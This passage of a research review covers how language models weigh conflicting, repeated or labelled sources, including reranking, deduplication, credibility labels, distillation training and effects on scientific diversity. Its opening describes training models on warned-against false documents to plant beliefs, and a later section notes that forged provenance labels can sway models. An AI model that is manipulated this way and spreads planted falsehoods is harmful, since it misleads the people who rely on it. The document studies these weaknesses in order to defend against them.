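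Even an explicit warning may not stop a model from absorbing a falsehood. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on false documents that opened with a warning that they had been inserted to make the model believe something false. The models could recognise the documents as false when asked, but training on them still strengthened belief in their contents. The warning clearly weakened this effect only for the most outrageous claims.

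### Learning which sources prove right

A model can also learn from experience which labels to trust. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) showed this with invented aliases for famous people. In a line such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", the tag "qwerty" is a random string that stands for a source, and the line means that xyz is Cleopatra.

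The first stage trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on such definitions, along with questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions under one tag always fitted the answers, while those under the other never did. The second stage trained the model on new definitions under both tags, with no questions to show which were right. The model then answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions carried the tag whose definitions had fitted the answers in the first stage.

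The effect was small. It first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters, grew with model size, and was stronger when the tags were more reliable. When the researchers asked directly for the person behind an alias, the model did better with definitions under a new tag than with those under the reliable one. The researchers had no explanation for this, but the model may have learned to discount the bad source more than to trust the good one. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) later proposed that models in such experiments infer how reliable a source is because that would explain the rest of what they have read.

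This kind of learning needs no official ranking of sources, but it rewards agreement with the rest of the training text rather than truth. If most of that text gives 1934, a registry that gives 1931 will look unreliable, even if 1931 is correct.

### Ranking pages and removing copies

A developer can adjust a search system without retraining the model. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply a page's similarity to the question by a reliability weight for its type of source:

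$$\text{score}(q,d) = \text{sim}(q,d) \times \lambda(s)$$

Here q is the question, d the document and s its source type. On 120 health documents, precision among the top five results rose from 0.48 to 0.72. The test relied on each document's label to identify weak sources correctly, which it would not do for a cloned newspaper site. A single weight for a whole type of source is also wrong for the exceptions. If registries have a weight of 1 and personal websites 0.5, a registry page with a similarity of 0.6 scores 0.6 and ranks above the retired engineer's page on the same bridge, which has a similarity of 0.9 but scores 0.45.

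Search agents can apply their own source ordering through the queries they write. In *DeepStress* (2026), agents based on GPT models named a particular website or type of source in their queries more often when the pages they had already found looked untrustworthy. A developer who changes only the ranking formula may overlook this behavior.

Reliability weights don't correct for repetition, because fifty copies from one type of source all get the same weight. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) used software that linked 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles to a near-copy at another outlet. They then gave the model only one report from each chain of copies.

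One test of the filter used 15,084 real articles with planted claims. Without the filter, Microsoft's phi4 accepted 57% to 67% of the lies. With it, phi4 accepted 9% of lies spread by plain copies, 14% of those spread by AI rewrites, and 34% when the rewrites included invented details. The filter also lowered the share of truths phi4 accepted by 2.4 percentage points, and the share a small Llama model accepted by 10 points.

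Comparing the wording caught none of the AI rewrites, so the team also checked whether a later report named anyone or anything new. That check caught most of the AI rewrites but recognised only 17% of ordinary articles that drew on the same source as an earlier one. Neither check would detect outlets that agree on a lie without copying each other.

Removing whole articles can also throw away evidence. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) groups documents by where they got a particular claim. Two newspapers might both take the bridge's opening date from the registry but interview different witnesses about the ceremony. They would then count as one source for the date and two for the ceremony.

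### Labels and attention

Another option is to show the model every document with a credibility label. In 2024, *Not All Contexts Are Equal* reported that even ChatGPT responded little to such labels in its prompt. The researchers had to train models on about 15,000 labelled examples to make them use the ratings.

The correct response to a label giving a source's accuracy can sometimes be calculated. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with four options and told them what an outside predictor had picked. If the predictor is right 25% of the time and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random, it picks D with probability 0.25 when D is right and 0.75/3 = 0.25 when D is wrong. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the pick gives no information about the answer. If the predictor is right 0% of the time, a pick of D rules D out. Yet a Gemma and a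 Qwen model both moved substantially towards the predictor's choice in each case.

Telling models that reports are copies has mixed results too. Metales and colleagues showed models three identical reports of a lie about an invented person, with or without a note that all three were reprints of one wire story. The note cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance of the lies from 76% to zero, but made no significant difference to phi4 or the small Llama model. The same problem is harder with medical papers. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models could recognise when several papers reported the same trial but still give them too much combined weight.

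Impostors can also exploit a label's wording. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claimed origin changes how much weight models give to evidence even when nothing confirms the claim. If the label is just text on the page, whoever writes the page can include a false one.

If a model makes little use of labels, developers can change its attention, the mechanism that controls how strongly each part of a text affects the rest. *CrAM* (2024) finds the parts of the network where attention matters most and reduces their attention to documents with low credibility scores. This improved the rate of exactly correct answers by more than 20% on two sets of questions. Someone still has to supply the scores, and a company that uses a model through an API usually can't change its attention.

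*CrEst* (2025) estimates the scores without human ratings, partly from how similar the documents are to each other. If similarity raises a document's score, copies of the same document would all score well, so a developer would need to remove the duplicates first.

### What prompts achieve

Instructions in the prompt are the easiest remedy to try. Ashkinaze and colleagues recommend telling deployed search assistants to rate a source's reliability before they use it. *ConflictScore* (2026) tested a similar instruction on questions about common misconceptions, and Song and colleagues tested prompts about online shops.

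| Instruction | Tested by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the site's reliability, then move further for reliable sites | Ashkinaze and colleagues | Correlation between movement and reliability rose from about 0.03 to 0.089 |
| Treat the answer as a problem in Bayesian updating | Ashkinaze and colleagues | Models distinguished sources better but moved too far and gave up more correct answers |
| Assess the documents' trustworthiness before rewriting the answer | *ConflictScore* | Score rose from 85.03 to 85.19 |
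| A shop's web address has no relation to the price | Song and colleagues | Choice of the preferred shop changed by 1.3 points at most |
| The less favoured shop usually sells cheap products | Song and colleagues | Choice of the preferred shop fell by 7 to 23 points |

The rating instruction roughly triples a very weak correlation, so it is worth including but can't replace an ordering that works. The shop results suggest why general instructions have so little effect. Telling models that a shop's address was irrelevant didn't change their assumptions about the shop, while giving them a different assumption changed what they chose. But to supply that assumption, the developer has to know which shop the model disfavours, and the new assumption may be false.

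Song's team also found a remedy that supplies information the models lacked. When a listing gave no price, the models had been inferring that preferred shops were cheap. Adding the same price to both listings reduced the preference by 3 to 28 points. For a conflict about dates, the equivalent would be to show how each source got the date, so that the model has less need to infer this from the source's name.

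### Training a model to resist copies

Further training can change preferences that prompts barely affect. Before this training, three small models chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy and AliExpress 54% to 63% of the time when the products were equally good. After Song and colleagues trained them on pairs in which Amazon had the better product half the time, the models chose Amazon 50% to 52% of the time. When Amazon had the better product in 20% of the training pairs, they chose it 18% to 25% of the time. A developer can evidently create, remove or reverse a preference between sources with a few thousand examples.

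Schuster and colleagues wanted to remove the effect of repetition and leave the preferences alone. Their method works as follows:

1. They took Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, and froze one copy as the "teacher". A second copy, the "student", received about 16 million extra parameters, the only ones that training could change.
2. They wrote 1,500 conflicts between newspapers and private individuals. Each had a plain version with one table per side, and a repeated version in which one of the tables, chosen at random, appeared twice.
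3. The teacher answered the plain version. The student answered both versions, and training pushed both of its answers towards the teacher's single answer.
4. They finished with 200 training steps on the plain versions only, to recover more of the original preferences.

Training minimised this loss, a number that measures how far the student is from the target:

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.2\, D(t_U \parallel s_U) + 0.8\, D(t_U \parallel s_R)$$

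Here t and s are the answer probabilities of the teacher and the student. U marks the plain version and R the repeated one. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. The first term keeps the student's ordinary preferences close to the teacher's. The second term, which has four times the weight, penalises the student for changing its answer when a table appears twice.

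Suppose the teacher gives 1931 a probability of 70% on the plain version, and repeating the rival table lowers that to 40%. The student starts identical to the teacher, so the first term is zero. The second is 0.8 × 0.184, or about 0.15. Training can bring the loss to zero only if the student assigns 1931 a probability of 70% on both versions.

The researchers tested the student on new entities and on two types of source absent from its training, government agencies and social media accounts. They also added a prompt telling it to assess the sources' credibility, so the results reflect both the training and the prompt.

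| Conflict | Repetition effect, before and after | Original preference for government, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | 45.9 → 9.55 points | 29.6 → 21.5 points |
| Government against social media | 33.2 → 7.2 points | 3.4 → 9.1 points |

In the first row, the repetition effect fell by 79.2% and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference. These figures replace the 99.8% and 88.8% in the paper's first version. The method greatly reduces the repetition effect but also weakens the preference it was meant to protect.

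The loss contains no correct answers, so the student learns the teacher's ordering, whether or not it is right. Getting a better ordering would require putting it into the teacher first, for example with balanced training pairs like those of Song's team.

### Does resisting copies weaken real agreement?

After training, the student treated two accounts that each had their own table more like two accounts named above a single table. That is reasonable for two anonymous posts with identical wording, which may well be copies. In the bridge example, the registry should outweigh even two independent posters, but not eight. Schuster's team did not test groups larger than two. None of the training examples added a new independent source, so the student was not trained to respond to one.

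The clearest evidence of this danger comes from *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, in which Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models six reports about a yes-or-no fact, three from each of two sources. Each report was right 65% of the time, and the prompt explained how correlated the errors were between reports from the same source. The researchers could therefore calculate the exact probability a perfect reasoner would give.

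If a claim starts at even odds, three agreeing reports from one source, each 65% likely to be right and with independent errors, raise its odds to (0.65/0.35)³ ≈ 6.4, or a probability of 86%. If the three reports are exact copies, the probability is only 65%. Real reports often fall in between, as when three journalists read the same press release and one of them also phones the registry.

| Correlation between errors | Independent reports that three agreeing reports are worth |
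|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 1 |

Shao's team then told the models to count each source only once. When the errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the rule in all 744 cases, and their answers got worse. Their average squared distance from the exact probability rose by 0.044, almost exactly the error the rule itself introduces, so their answers must have been nearly perfect without it. For the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, the instruction made answers worse when errors were independent and improved them by about as much when the reports were copies. GPT-6 Luna often failed to follow the rule, yet its answers improved slightly even when errors were independent.

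A blanket rule against repetition can harm the strongest models most, because they can already weigh partly dependent reports when told how dependent the reports are. But a search assistant rarely has that information, and a cautious rule may still be the better choice when copying is common.

A model could be trained to give the right answer instead of a teacher's. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) trains models towards the result of Bayes' rule, given a record of which reports derive from which. A copied post should leave the model's confidence unchanged, while a new independent post should raise it. This fixes the flaw in copying a teacher, but someone still has to find out who copied whom.

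### Who loses from an ordering

Any ordering that relies on past ratings favours sources that already have them. A new local newspaper has none. If a search system gives it a low weight for that reason, few assistants will read it, and it will get few chances to earn ratings. Song and colleagues warn that feeding agents' choices back into training could strengthen the agents' preferences and concentrate attention on sources they already favour.

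AI search may, however, spread attention more widely than ordinary search does. *SourceBench* (2026) compared the sources that AI systems returned with the first five pages of Google's results. GPT-5, which scored best for source quality, had the least overlap with Google, and the lowest-scoring system had the most. A capable assistant can evidently find good pages that a popularity-based ranking ranks low. But some search index had still included those pages, and the comparison doesn't show how new or small the sites were.

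The loss is probably greatest in languages where raters have assessed few sources. Suppose someone asks in Dagbani, a language of northern Ghana, about a local bridge. A local radio station's page has a similarity of 0.9, but no rater has heard of the station, so it gets a default weight of 0.5. A rated English-language travel site has a similarity of 0.6 and a weight of 1. The travel site ranks higher, with a score of 0.6 to the station's 0.45, although the station is much more likely to have sent someone to the bridge.

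People asking about such places also need good sources the most. Ashkinaze's team found that models' first answers were 93% more accurate for members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, than for other countries. Models also used outside information best on the question sets where they were already most accurate. The experiment shows a gap between countries, but all the questions were in English, so the gap between languages could be larger or smaller.

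### Shared mistakes

A source ordering can make individual answers more accurate but collective decisions worse. Suppose 1,000 voters each consult a different source that is right 85% of the time, and the sources err independently. About 150 voters will be misinformed, but the majority will almost certainly be right. If all 1,000 instead use an assistant that relies on one source with 90% accuracy, each voter is more likely to be right, but there is a 10% chance that all of them are wrong.

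Using several assistants helps only if they make different mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues reported in 2025 that, on one large set of test results, when two language models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* warns that three AI agents that share a model family or document collection may provide much less independent evidence than the number of messages suggests.

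Developers have to weigh this loss against the mistakes the ordering prevents. For a bridge's opening date, 90% accuracy is better than 85%, because nobody combines the answers. The loss matters for votes, juries and research, where people rely on others to catch what they missed.

### Questions that people stop asking

In science, too much agreement can also end an inquiry early. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this in computer models of research communities, published in 2007 and 2010. Each simulated scientist tries whichever of two treatments currently looks better and shares the results with some of the others. Everyone then updates their beliefs and chooses again. Zollman found that communities with fewer connections took longer to agree but were more likely to settle on the better treatment.

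The reason is that people stop collecting evidence about a treatment once they abandon it. Say an established treatment works half the time and a new one works 55% of the time. Five teams each try the new one on ten patients and drop it if it helps fewer than half. If they pool their results, there is about a 20% chance that it helps fewer than half of the 50 patients and all five teams drop it. If each team sees only its own results, any one team has a 26% chance of dropping it, but the chance that all five do is about 0.1%. Teams that continue can later produce results that persuade the others to try it again.

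Zollman's historical example is research on stomach ulcers. In 1954, a study of more than a thousand patients found no bacteria in the stomach, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize. In 1970, an assistant that ranked sources by prestige would have given every young researcher who asked the same wrong answer.

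Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed in 2017 that fewer connections among researchers help only when the problem is hard, for example when the treatments are nearly equal and the data are scarce. On easier problems, free communication saves time and barely reduces accuracy. Zollman also found that a well-connected community can do well if its members hold their initial views stubbornly enough, because temporary disagreement protects the inquiry. An assistant might harm inquiry by giving every researcher the same shortlist of promising ideas, but not by giving everyone the same registry date.

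### Keeping an ordering open to change

Regular re-rating would stop sources from relying on an old reputation, but a score based on a long record can hide a sudden decline. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) describes a system that updates each source's cumulative reliability score from users' feedback. Suppose a site has been right on 950 of 1,000 claims, and a new owner then lets its accuracy fall to 60%. After another 100 claims, its lifetime average is still 92%, while its average over the last 200 claims is 78%. The shorter record reacts faster but is noisier, and neither would have caught the CDC's revised autism page on the day it appeared. User feedback also raises the scores of sources whose answers users like, unless someone checks which answers were right.

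For sources without ratings, a developer could judge reliability from the text itself. *TRACE* (2025) trained a small model to score articles for reliability and tested it only on sources that were not in its training data. This method would give the Dagbani radio station its own score if the model handled the language, but an unreliable source that imitated reliable writing well could also get a high score.

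An assistant could give unrated sources a chance to build a record by reserving a share of the pages it reads for them. Suppose it reads ten pages for each of a million questions and reserves 5% of those pages, or 500,000. If assessing a source takes roughly 200 checked claims, the assistant could assess at most 2,500 sources. If unrated pages are right 60% of the time and rated ones 90%, the average accuracy of the pages it reads falls from 90% to 88.5%.

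The loss in the answers could be smaller, because the assistant can read an unrated page and record whether its claims hold up without using those claims in its answers. It should do this for drug doses. The larger burden is checking 500,000 claims, which software can do easily only where a trusted record already exists. Spammers would also set up thousands of new sites to fill the reserved places, so a developer would have to limit how many of them each owner could take.

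Developers could protect diversity more directly by ranking sources differently for different users on open research questions. Two scientists who asked which ulcer treatments deserve study would then get partly different reading lists, and the assistant could tell each that other lists exist.
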